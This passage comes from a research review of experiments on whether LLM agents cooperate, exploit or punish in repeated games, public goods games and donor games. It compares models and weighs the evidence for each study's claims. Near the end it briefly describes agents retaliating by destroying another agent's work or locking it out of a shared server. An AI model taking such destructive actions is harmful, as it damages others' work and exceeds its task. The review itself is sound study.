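4. A Moran process replaces one random player with a copy of another, favouring those with more points. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until all twelve have the same attitude.

Each population contains strategies from a single model, so it mixes attitudes but not models. If aggressive strategies take over, that means all of the model's users would end up giving it aggressive instructions.

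Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times per condition with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When each attitude started with four of the twelve players, the aggressive attitude took over in 13% to 19% of runs for GPT-4o and 4% to 16% for Claude. If attitude made no difference to earnings, the aggressive attitude would take over in a third of runs. The ranges cover three ways of asking the model for a strategy: requesting it directly, having the model criticise and rewrite its first answer, or having it first plan for a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation.

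These are the average points per round for GPT-4o's strategies after a direct request:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive earns | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative earns | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Aggressive players earn less than cooperators in a mostly cooperative group, but more once enough of the group is aggressive. Selection therefore works against a small aggressive minority, which is called an invasion barrier, and the outcome depends on the starting mix. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, both kinds initially earned about 1.94 points a round, so selection favoured neither. The aggressive attitude took over in 66% of those runs, almost exactly the two thirds expected by chance.

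### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with 12 players but with 500 runs per condition. Each model turned its own strategies into code, so differences between models could come from their programming rather than their strategies. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed this problem in August by having GPT-5.4 Mini write all the programs for four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

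The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over. Each range covers twelve combinations of model and request. Noise reversed one move in ten.

| Starting mix | Noise | Expected from luck | May, four Western models | August, four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | No | 33% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| Equal shares | Yes | 33% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| Two thirds aggressive | No | 67% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
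| Two thirds aggressive | Yes | 67% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

Without noise, aggression was nearly always a disadvantage, even when most players started with it. In the bottom row, aggressive players start as a two-thirds majority, which would take over in 67% of runs by luck alone. High percentages there don't by themselves show that aggression is an advantage. Aggression exceeded that rate in only three of the twelve Western combinations. All three used Google's models, and one of them, at 70%, is within sampling error of 67%. Aggression also exceeded 67% in six of the twelve Chinese combinations.

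The prompting method greatly affected how often Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over. In runs without noise that started from equal shares, strategies written after a direct request took over 2% of the time, compared with 23% for those Claude had criticised and rewritten. When the aggressive strategies started with a two-thirds majority, the figure rose from 12% to 59%. The rewritten strategies did better because they cooperated more. Two of them averaged 2.43 points a round against each other, compared with 1.00 for two of the originals. Full cooperation brings 3 points, so a takeover by the rewritten strategies would lower scores much less than a takeover by the originals. The strategies are called aggressive because Claude was instructed to make them so, but their behaviour can be fairly cooperative.

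Differences between companies are harder to interpret. After a direct request, with equal starting shares and no noise, the Chinese models' aggressive takeover rate ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their average was 5%, the same as for the four Western models. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory matters more than the country. But the study included only one model from each Chinese laboratory, so a laboratory's influence can't be distinguished from that of the model version. Google's two models also differed more than any two Chinese models did (2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro).

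As a check on the programming, a different model rewrote the code for 8 of every 75 strategies in the Chinese comparison. The takeover rate of aggressive strategies changed by at most 4 percentage points. This is reassuring but not a strong test, because about nine tenths of the programs stayed the same. In five of the twelve combinations, the rewrite changed whether the cooperative or the neutral attitude won more often, but this matters little because strategies of both kinds almost always cooperated when they met.

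### What noise changes

A test without noise can be very misleading. With a direct request and equal shares, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs without noise, the lowest rate of the twelve, and in 44% of runs with noise, the highest.

This is partly because noise disrupts cooperation among cooperators. Suppose eight tit-for-tat players and four players that always defect play 1,000-round matches. Without noise, the tit-for-tat players average 2.27 points a round and the defectors 1.00. If one move in ten goes wrong, two tit-for-tat players get only 2.25 from each other, while the defectors gain from accidental cooperation. The tit-for-tat players then average 1.87 and the defectors 1.52, so tit-for-tat's lead shrinks from 127% to 23%. Noise hurt some models' strategies more than it hurts tit-for-tat. After a direct request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies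 earned 2.99 points a round from one another without noise and 2.07 with it.

In a population of only twelve, a small lead leaves a lot to luck. If the other players always earn *r* times as much as the aggressive ones, four aggressive players out of twelve take over with probability

(*r*⁴ − 1) / (*r*¹² − 1).

GPT-4o's rewritten strategies fit this well. In noisy games, the cooperative strategies earned more than the aggressive ones against every type of opponent, but only about 5% more overall. The formula gives the aggressive attitude a 27% chance of taking over, and it did so in 28% of runs. In a population of 120 with the same 5% gap and starting shares, that chance would be about 2%. Many of the aggressive takeovers in noisy games therefore result from the small population and would be rare in a large one.

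Qwen3-Max's 44% is too far above a third to be luck, so its aggressive strategies must have had a real advantage at some stage. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise may explain such cases. Without noise, a defection after a long run of cooperation is clearly an attempt to exploit the partner, but with noise it may be a mistake, and a partner that allows for mistakes will put up with some exploitation.

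### When different models compete

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put different models into the same population and had them choose every move. Most of their tournaments began with 24 players, two of each type: a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten programs such as tit-for-tat. Each tournament had five phases. Between phases, the number of players of each type was multiplied by the square of that type's score relative to the average, then rounded. The models were told the chance that a game would end after each round.

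| Chance that the game ends after each round | Average number of rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash players, start → end | GPT-4o mini players, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2 → 16 | 2 → 0 |

In the shortest games, Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96%. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and the only type to survive alongside Gemini was a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. This agrees with the theory, in which reciprocators can't out-earn defectors when games average two rounds or fewer. Gemini also cooperated most of the time when games were longer. GPT-4o mini died out because it kept cooperating even when its partner would hardly ever get a chance to respond, not because it was cooperative in general.

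The middle row is weak evidence for the stable balance that Payne and Alloui-Cros see in it. None of the twelve types gained or lost a player in that tournament, but rounding is a simpler explanation. A type with two players gets a third only if it scores at least 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores more than 13% below, so a model with a steady 10% advantage would never have grown. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

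Another tournament began with 20 players, four each of five types: Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, and a player that moves at random. When each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, Claude finished with five players, Gemini and the program with six each, GPT-4o mini with three and the random type with none. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. After a partner had exploited it, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude forgave far more often than the one-in-three limit from theory and still gained a player, perhaps because the random players disappeared early and the others rarely tried to exploit it.

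These models are old, but selection also favoured some models over others in *CoopEval* (2026). A population that started with equal shares of several models eventually lost GPT-4o and two others.

### Learning from the survivors

Owners can also improve an agent by showing it what worked for others. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early test of this, using models that newer ones have since replaced. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, they were paired at random, and one agent in each pair chose how much to give its partner, which received twice that amount.

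No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could not return a donor's gift. But the donor could see what share of its resources the recipient had given away in the previous round, what that gift's recipient had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. An agent could therefore benefit from being generous through its reputation.

Vallinder and Hughes tested selection by success in populations that each used a single model. After each game, the six richest agents stayed and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each model had five runs of ten generations. Cooperation grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in three of their five runs. GPT-4o agents became slightly poorer over the generations in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable improvement.

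The first generation's generosity seems to have been important. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one. Final wealth exaggerates differences in behaviour, because gifts double in value and recipients can pass them on. If everyone gave away 60% each time instead of 50%, average final wealth would be about 930 units instead of 390.

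There are signs that cooperation grew both because generous agents survived and because Claude tends to write a more generous strategy whenever it revises one. In Claude's best run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. Claude's new agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous.

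In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in a different task. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions, and those that ran out of money went bankrupt. Claude then wrote instructions for their replacements by varying those of successful agents. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control version, the agents to remove and the agents to copy were chosen at random, but accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The increase in the control was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions could account for up to half of the improvement. A donor game with randomly chosen survivors would provide the same check for cooperation.

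In another of their markets, agents paid for every token they wrote but nothing for wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. The agents did not know the payment rules and got no feedback. Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure cooperation, but it could disappear in the same way if cooperative agents also tended to have a trait that owners select against, such as high running costs.

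Vallinder and Hughes also tried a version in which donors could spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. Claude's agents ended up richer than without this option, Gemini's much poorer, and GPT-4o's about the same. Gemini's agents punished in 14.3% of encounters, GPT-4o's in 1.7%, and Claude's in 0.06%. Claude's agents punished far too rarely for the punishments themselves to have made much difference. The threat of punishment may have helped them, since the prompt warned every agent that others might punish it. Or their gain may have been chance, which is hard to rule out because Claude's five runs differed so much.

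### Copying among 512 users

Willis and colleagues changed both the game and the copying rule in their 2026 study. Each of 512 simulated users has an assistant that runs on one of three models and has either a Collective or a Selfish attitude. The assistants play 20-round games in random groups, of 4 in one experiment and 64 in another, until everyone has played four games. Each user then looks at one other user, picked at random, and may copy both the model and the attitude. The probability of copying is

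1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible earnings to 1 for the highest. This gives 50% if they earned the same and 73% at the largest possible difference, so selection is fairly weak in any one generation. A few users also switch at random. Willis and colleagues simulated 2,000 generations 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the last 100 generations. In the table, total earnings run from 0%, the lowest total a group could earn, to 100%, the highest.

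| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Total earnings, groups of 4 | Total earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Large groups ended up mostly selfish and poor in every game. Selfish programs written by GPT-5.4 Mini did best in two games, with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. In small groups, many users still had Collective programs in the public goods and shared-stock games.

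Even in groups of four, selection worked against Collective users in the public goods game. They made up 40% of users, but would have made up about half if earnings had no influence. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, the Collective share fell to 18% and total earnings fell to 49%. In the shared-stock game, the Collective share fell to 12%, but earnings rose to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's Selfish programs, which manage a shared stock well when the group is small, so the choice of model protected the stock and the instruction to be selfish did little harm.

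### Do large groups fail because contributing pays back less?

The multiplier in the public goods game is 2, so a contributor in a group of *n* gets back 2/*n* of each unit contributed. That is 0.5 in a group of 4 but 0.03 in a group of 64. The contributor's net loss per unit therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.97, while the total benefit to the group stays at 2. Because the multiplier was the same for every group size, the experiment can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of the smaller return.

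The smaller return can explain only part of the difference. Users compare earnings on a scale from the lowest possible to the highest, and that range is wider in large groups. A member can earn between 0.5 and 2.5 units a round in a group of 4, and between 0.03 and 2.97 in a group of 64. Contributing lowers a member's earnings by 25% of the range in the small group and 33% in the large one, so the pressure on someone who always contributes is only about a third higher in the large group. Because contributing has a net cost at both sizes, programs that contributed less would have had the advantage in groups of four as well if the programs had not responded to one another.

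But the programs do react to others, and a single member has more influence in a small group. A conditional cooperator in a group of 4 responds to only three opponents, so one member's contribution can be enough to keep it contributing. In a group of 64, it responds to 63, so one contribution will rarely change what it does.

Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users are Collective, 31% of randomly formed groups of 4 contain at least three of them, while a group of 64 almost never has a Collective share that high. Some small groups therefore consist mostly of Collective users, who cooperate well and earn a lot. In large groups, everyone faces nearly the same mix, so a Selfish user benefits from about as many contributions as a Collective one and earns more by contributing less. Willis and colleagues favour this explanation, which biologists call group selection.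 The results barely changed when everyone played 16 games per generation instead of four, so they do not depend on a few users having a lucky series of groups.

The results also got worse in the other two games. The 2/*n* rule does not apply there, but a member of a larger group still gets less of the benefit from its own cooperation. In the collective-risk game, at least half of the group must contribute for everyone to get the benefit, so a contribution benefits its contributor only if the group would otherwise fall one short. If each of the others contributes with a probability of 50%, the chance of this is 37.5% in a group of 4 and about 10% in a group of 64. In the game with a shared stock, a member who takes less leaves more for later, but the others take most of it.

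Raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would be a direct test, since it would again return 0.5 for each unit. The same strategies could be reused because the programs take the multiplier as an input. If the large groups still collapsed, the low return could not be the main reason. If they recovered, the cause would remain uncertain, because cooperation would also be worth 16 times as much to the group.

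### Why pairs and groups give different results

GPT-5.4 Mini was tested in both lines of research, with very different results. In Zúñiga Bolívar's pairs, its aggressive strategies took over in at most 12% of runs that started from equal shares without noise, the lowest maximum of the four models. In the groups of 64, its Selfish programs were the most successful type in two of three games. One experiment asked for "aggressive" strategies and the other for "selfish" ones, but a difference this large probably has more to do with the rules than with the model.

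One reason is that cooperators playing in pairs can stop cooperating with a defector without losing anything in their other games. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies did this, so its aggressive strategies averaged 1.08 points a round against them, while the cooperative strategies earned 3.00 from each other. In a public goods game, contributors cannot withhold their contributions from a free rider alone. If 63 members of a group of 64 contribute, they earn 1.97 units each per round and the free rider earns 2.97.

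Cooperation also depends on how much agents know about each other. The programs in pairs can use the partner's whole history over 1,000 rounds, whereas those in groups learn only how many others contributed, for 20 rounds. Vallinder and Hughes changed only the amount of information in their game. When donors could see one step of past behaviour instead of three, cooperation grew less among Claude's agents, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), pairs of agents on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code. Agents told to deceive did not earn substantially more than their opponents. Strangers can therefore be safe partners if they know enough about each other, but both experiments used pairs, and nobody has tried the same with groups of 64.

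The length of the game also differs, and Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments suggest that this alone can reverse the outcome. In a match of 1,000 rounds, a successful defection at the start gains almost nothing compared with what later retaliation can take away. In a game of 20 rounds, that gain matters more. The programs also know which round is last, and nearly all the Selfish ones defect in it.

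The experiments also differ in what users can copy. In the single-model populations, users can change only the attitude. The 512 users can also switch models, so the most profitable selfish programs from any company can spread to everyone. That is how GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish programs could displace Claude's and Gemini's Collective ones. But a user who copies a successful neighbour gets a random program from the same model and attitude rather than the neighbour's own, so an unusually good conditional cooperator can't spread by itself. Owners who share exact prompts or code could copy such a program directly, but they could copy an unusually good free rider just as easily.

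Population size is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Luck matters much more among 12 players than among 512, but in games without noise, cooperative strategies usually earned more than aggressive ones. A larger population would make the cooperative strategies' success in pairs more certain, if they started above the invasion barrier.

Assistants that share an online service are closer to the anonymous groups of 64, so copying the most successful set-up is likely to reduce cooperation among them. If two companies' agents deal with each other every week, their situation is closer to that of the pairs, and selection should favour cooperation as long as errors are rare and neither company expects the relationship to end soon.

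## Do AI agents punish free riders, cooperators or nobody?

The programs in groups of 64 had no way to single out a free rider. Punishment makes this possible, but among people it supports cooperation only where they punish free riders clearly more than they punish contributors. In experiments, some AI agents punished free riders, some punished the most generous members and some never punished anyone. The same model can also behave differently when the options or the wording change.

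### Choosing a group with punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues let agents choose between a group that allowed punishment and one that didn't. Seven agents, all on the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and split it equally among that group's members. Every agent also had another 20 tokens for a second stage. Only members of the group with punishment could spend these on each other, paying 1 token either to take 3 tokens away from another member or to give that member 1. Agents could not talk, and they got new identification numbers every round.

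Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everybody contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes. The prompts included the rules but no goal.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Tokens lost to punishment, per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 4 |
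| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 15 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 12 |

If free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer, the four models without reasoning never free rode. The two o1 models did so more than half the time, and o3-mini on its high setting did so 30% of the time. On its lower settings, o3-mini mostly contributed about half its tokens, whatever the others did. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini on high come from one run each, compared with five for the others. GPT-5 and its successors at OpenAI, Llama 4 at Meta and V4 Pro at DeepSeek have since replaced all seven models.

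In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, every model rewarded more often than it punished. In the 2006 experiment it was based on, people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded.

Agents with a low ratio may still have punished often. The last column of the table is an estimate of how much they punished, based on their earnings. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. Without punishment, agents would earn 40 tokens plus 0.6 times their average contribution, so any shortfall must come from punishment. Llama's agents should have earned about 51 tokens a round but earned 47. They punished a fair amount, and their ratio is low only because they gave so many rewards. GPT-4o is the only model that hardly punished at all.

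With GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o3-mini on high, punishment cost each member of the sanctioning group at least 12 tokens, the most that full cooperation could have added. The o3-mini agents on high were left with 37 tokens a round, less than they would have had if nobody had ever contributed or punished.

These averages do not show who was punished. Llama's agents always contributed more than 5 tokens, so every member they punished must have done so too. The punishment could still have been prosocial if the punishers had contributed more than the members they punished.

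The threat of punishment does not seem to be why Llama's agents contributed. When the experimenters reduced the damage from punishment from 3 tokens to 1, contributions stayed at 94% of the maximum. When they tripled the price of punishing, contributions were 92%. They ran each variant only once, and none removed punishment altogether, which would have been the clearest test.

### The 16-city game with Qwen agents

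*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft Teo released in June 2026, comes closest to repeating Herrmann and colleagues' experiment with AI agents. Groups of four played ten rounds with the same tokens, return from the pot and deduction points as in the original experiment. All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models from Alibaba, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

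| Size, billions of parameters | Final-round contribution, no punishment | Final-round contribution, with punishment | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Punishment received and then given (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
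| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered them at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

The human figure is so large partly because people's contributions collapse over ten rounds when nobody can punish. The agents' contributions generally held steady or rose without punishment, so there was no collapse to prevent. But even the most generous agents kept more than 4 tokens in the final round, so punishment could have raised contributions but did not.

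### Who got punished

The targeting slope measures how much more punishment a member receives for each extra token they contribute. A negative slope means that low contributors are punished more. A member who contributes all 20 tokens receives 5 fewer punishment points than a free rider at a slope of −0.25, and about 12 more at a slope of 0.62.

Punishment makes contributing worthwhile only if the slope is below −0.2, because a player gains 0.6 tokens by keeping a token instead of contributing it, and loses 3 tokens for each deduction point received. If Teo's slopes count deduction points, only the largest model meets this condition, and its agents still did not contribute more.

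Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more. Teo compares this to the antisocial punishment in some of the 16 cities, but it goes further, because in Andrews's reanalysis of the human data, contributing more did not attract more punishment in any city. There is also no trend by size, since the slope is close to zero for the smallest model, strongly positive for the second smallest and close to zero again for the third.

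A slope is only a rough guide to antisocial punishment because it doesn't account for what the punisher contributed. It is also zero both when a group punishes nobody and when it punishes everybody equally.

### Is revenge really absent?

Teo found little sign of the revenge seen among people. The punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it gave in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. Revenge also can't explain why the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters targeted high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo concludes that these agents punish contributors by reflex, regardless of what has happened before.

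The prompts may be a simpler explanation for the low correlations. Teo's appendix, which is meant to reproduce every prompt exactly, includes a punishment prompt that lists only the current round's contributions, not any punishment the agent received earlier. The contribution prompts don't mention that a punishment stage will follow. If the appendix is complete, an agent could notice past punishment only as lower earnings in its record, and only if the record subtracted it. The agents would then have had little chance to take revenge and little reason to fear punishment, so the experiment cannot rule out that they would do either if they knew about it.

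The software also recorded a zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer. Teo expects this to have little effect on the slopes and correlations, but random zeros make both look weaker than they are.

### One sanction with four names

To test whether models react to the word "punishment" rather than to what the sanction does, Teo ran the same game at four sizes with the sanction labelled "deduction", "fee", "points" or "punishment", keeping its price and effect the same. Contributions were highest with "punishment" at three of the four sizes and lowest with it at the fourth, so the harsher word did not consistently lower contributions.

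Teo takes this as evidence that the cost of the sanction, not its name, lowers contributions, but the name made a big difference in some cases. Agents with 14 billion parameters contributed 5.9 tokens in the final round when the sanction was called "points" and 10.7 when it was called "punishment". That gap is twice as large as the biggest effect of introducing punishment. Agents with 7 billion parameters ended up contributing slightly more when the sanction was called a "fee" than they did in the game without punishment.

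Two of the same Qwen 2.5 models also behaved differently in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which used almost identical rules. Without punishment, the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 9.6 tokens in the final round, compared with 15.6 in Teo's game. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 15.8, compared with 12.5. Teo's effects of at most 2.3 tokens are hard to trust when contributions differ by 3 to 6 tokens between such similar set-ups.

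### Other small models

The broader finding, that punishment fails to raise contributions among small open models, has more support. Bin Tareaf could compare nine models with and without punishment, and in four of them final-round contributions were lower with punishment, by up to 10.6 tokens. In the typical model, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs and spent 2.5 tokens each per round on it. Including the tokens taken from the punished agents, this destroys 10 tokens per agent, almost all of the 12 that full cooperation could bring. Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

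Contributions tended to fall further in models that punished more (a rank correlation of −0.84). The correlation can't show whether heavy punishment discouraged contributors or falling contributions provoked more punishment. Four of the eleven models with complete results also had little room to contribute more, since they already contributed at least 97% of their tokens by the end of the game without punishment.

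Bin Tareaf's models were all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so both experiments provide little evidence about how the most capable models behave.

### When punishing is the only way to respond

Larger models punish readily in a simpler setting. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a one-off game in which one player splits 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can then wipe out the splitter's earnings by giving up a set number of points, which varies from 0 to 9. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished more often than the 1,017 people who played the same game. People punished more as the split became more unfair, while the models punished at a high rate whenever the split was unequal, even at 16 points to 14. The number of points given up generally affected the models less than it affected people.

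This punishment went mainly to unfair players, so it resembles prosocial punishment. But the observer could only punish or accept. DeepSeek-V3 also played in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where it could reward as well as punish, and it gave 20 rewards for every punishment. A model's willingness to punish evidently depends on what other options it has.

When Liu and colleagues asked players to rate their emotions before deciding, people punished more, and three of the four models increased their punishment by even more. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), all agents punished an unfair player until the experimenters gave them individual personas. With personas, 65% punished when others could see it and 49% when nobody could.

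Some one-off tests cannot detect antisocial punishment. Li and Shirado let a model give up 6 points to take 30 away from a partner who had just given it nothing. The only possible target was a free rider, so a model that punishes everybody would still appear to be defending cooperation.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents trade goods in a simulated market for 200 rounds and told each to care only about its own earnings. In one version, agents could anonymously pay 1 unit to take 3 from any other agent. Over the first 50 rounds, before the experimenters added deliberate cheats, agents in this version earned 189 units each, compared with 318 in a market without sanctions.

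Ng and Shen blame second-order free riding. That would explain why sanctions did not help, but not why the market with sanctions did 41% worse than the one without. If nobody punishes, the two markets should perform about the same. More likely, agents did punish one another and lost much of their earnings that way, or the option to punish made them trade less. Each version ran only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

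### Agents that punish because they were told to

In some simulations, the experimenters decide in advance who punishes. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight agents on Llama 3 70B eat out in groups of four and split the bill equally. Each agent could order a cheap meal, which counts as cooperating, or an expensive one at the others' expense. The prompt gave every agent one of four strategies:

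- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes anyone who does not.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and the cheap one from then on.
- A moralist orders the cheap meal and punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish.

After each meal, agents could switch to the strategy of another agent that had done better. In the four simulations where punishment cost its target three or six times as much as it cost the punisher, the two punishing strategies drove out the reluctant cooperators. In the other two, where the experimenters left the costs to the model, the reluctant cooperators took over.

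The agents' orders always matched their assigned strategies, and their punishments nearly always did. This shows that the model can follow an instruction to punish, but not that it tends to punish without one. Given how closely it followed instructions, it might well have punished anyone who ordered the cheap meal if the prompt had told it to. Testing for a tendency to punish requires a prompt that leaves the decision open, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts did.

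The strategies also make success easier than it would be in practice, because the only defectors are reluctant cooperators, which always reform after one punishment, and nobody takes revenge. Moralists punish easy-going cooperators for not punishing, which is antisocial punishment by the usual definition, although its purpose here is to protect cooperation.

An agent's owner can probably get it to punish free riders, or to punish rivals for cooperating, just by telling it to.

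### What nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment appears to both let agents on different models punish one another and record whether they punish cooperators. Each group described above ran on a single model. There also seem to be no results on how the strongest current models punish in a public goods game.

The closest evidence is about what such models expect of people. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) described 450 everyday norm violations, such as taking credit for a coworker's work, to 871 people and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked how family members, acquaintances and strangers would react. In 60% of their answers about strangers, people said the strangers would do nothing. The models predicted gossip, confrontation and other sanctions more often than people did, although the three leading models expected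 more restraint from strangers.

An agent that overestimates how much others punish might contribute more to avoid being punished, or punish more because it treats punishment as normal. Rai and colleagues tested only predictions, so either is possible. Even a model that correctly predicts that people usually don't punish may still punish when it has the option.

Culture is another gap in the research, which is surprising given how much it seems to matter among people. *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (2024) had AI agents punish unfair players but did not compare cultures. Prompt language would be an easy place to start, since *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* found that it can reverse how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma. It is unknown whether it also changes whom a model punishes.

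### The 16-city experiment with models instead of cities

Herrmann and colleagues' protocol could fill most of these gaps with few changes. A pool of agents running the same model would replace each city's participants, and the rules of the game would stay the same. The prompts would have to state that a deduction stage follows each contribution and how many points the agent received in earlier rounds.

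Models probably differ enough to make the comparison worthwhile. In the donor game, Gemini's agents punished more than 200 times as often as Claude's.

The next step is to mix the pools, which the original experiment never did, by putting two agents from one model and two from another in each group. A model that retaliates may punish nobody when grouped with its own copies, if none of them ever punishes it. In a group with a model that strictly punishes free riders, it may start punishing contributors. Testing each model separately would miss this, just as testing students only within their own city would.

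The main measure should be antisocial punishment as Herrmann and colleagues defined it. The targeting slope is a useful addition because it shows whether punishment makes contributing profitable. Agents on different models will contribute different amounts, so they will face different targets. For a fair comparison, each model should also decide whom to punish in the same set of cases, such as one where the other players contributed 0, 10 and 20 tokens. Bin Tareaf did something similar for bargaining by showing every model the same series of offers. Answers that the software cannot read should count as missing, not as zero.

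Revenge is easier to isolate with AI agents than with people, because experimenters can't make people forget who punished them. With AI agents, they can run every game a second time with past punishment deleted from the prompts and from the record of earnings. If antisocial punishment then disappears, it was a reaction to being punished. If it persists, as the first-round results for two of Teo's models suggest it might, something else leads the model to punish contributors.

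Every pool would need several versions of the prompt, with different labels for the sanction and different orders of the options. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A difference between two models means little if a change like that can reverse it. Some versions could also test for cultural differences by using other languages or personas from different countries.

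The experiment would take a manageable number of model calls. Over ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, each group makes 80 contribution decisions and 40 punishment decisions, for a total of 120 calls. Running 24 groups for each of 16 models takes about 46,000 calls. Mixing every possible pair of models would add about 346,000, and varying the wording would add more. A first study could mix only the pairs that differ most in how they punish.

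Sixteen models from five or six companies would not be independent cases, a weakness the human study shares. But researchers can switch a model's reasoning on or off, or change a single instruction, while keeping everything else the same. They could never do that with Athens or Boston, so researchers still dispute what causes the differences between cities.

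## Do AI agents retaliate, and how do their conflicts end?

The Qwen agents in Teo's experiment showed almost no sign of revenge, but they may never have been told in their prompts that anyone had punished them. Agents that can see what others did to them often do retaliate, and the damage depends on the tools they have. In a game, a defection makes the partner lose a set number of points, and both play again in the next round. An agent with real tools can destroy another agent's work or lock it out of a shared server. Retaliation supports cooperation only if the target gets another chance to cooperate, and an agent that has been locked out may not get one.

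### How models answer a defection in a game

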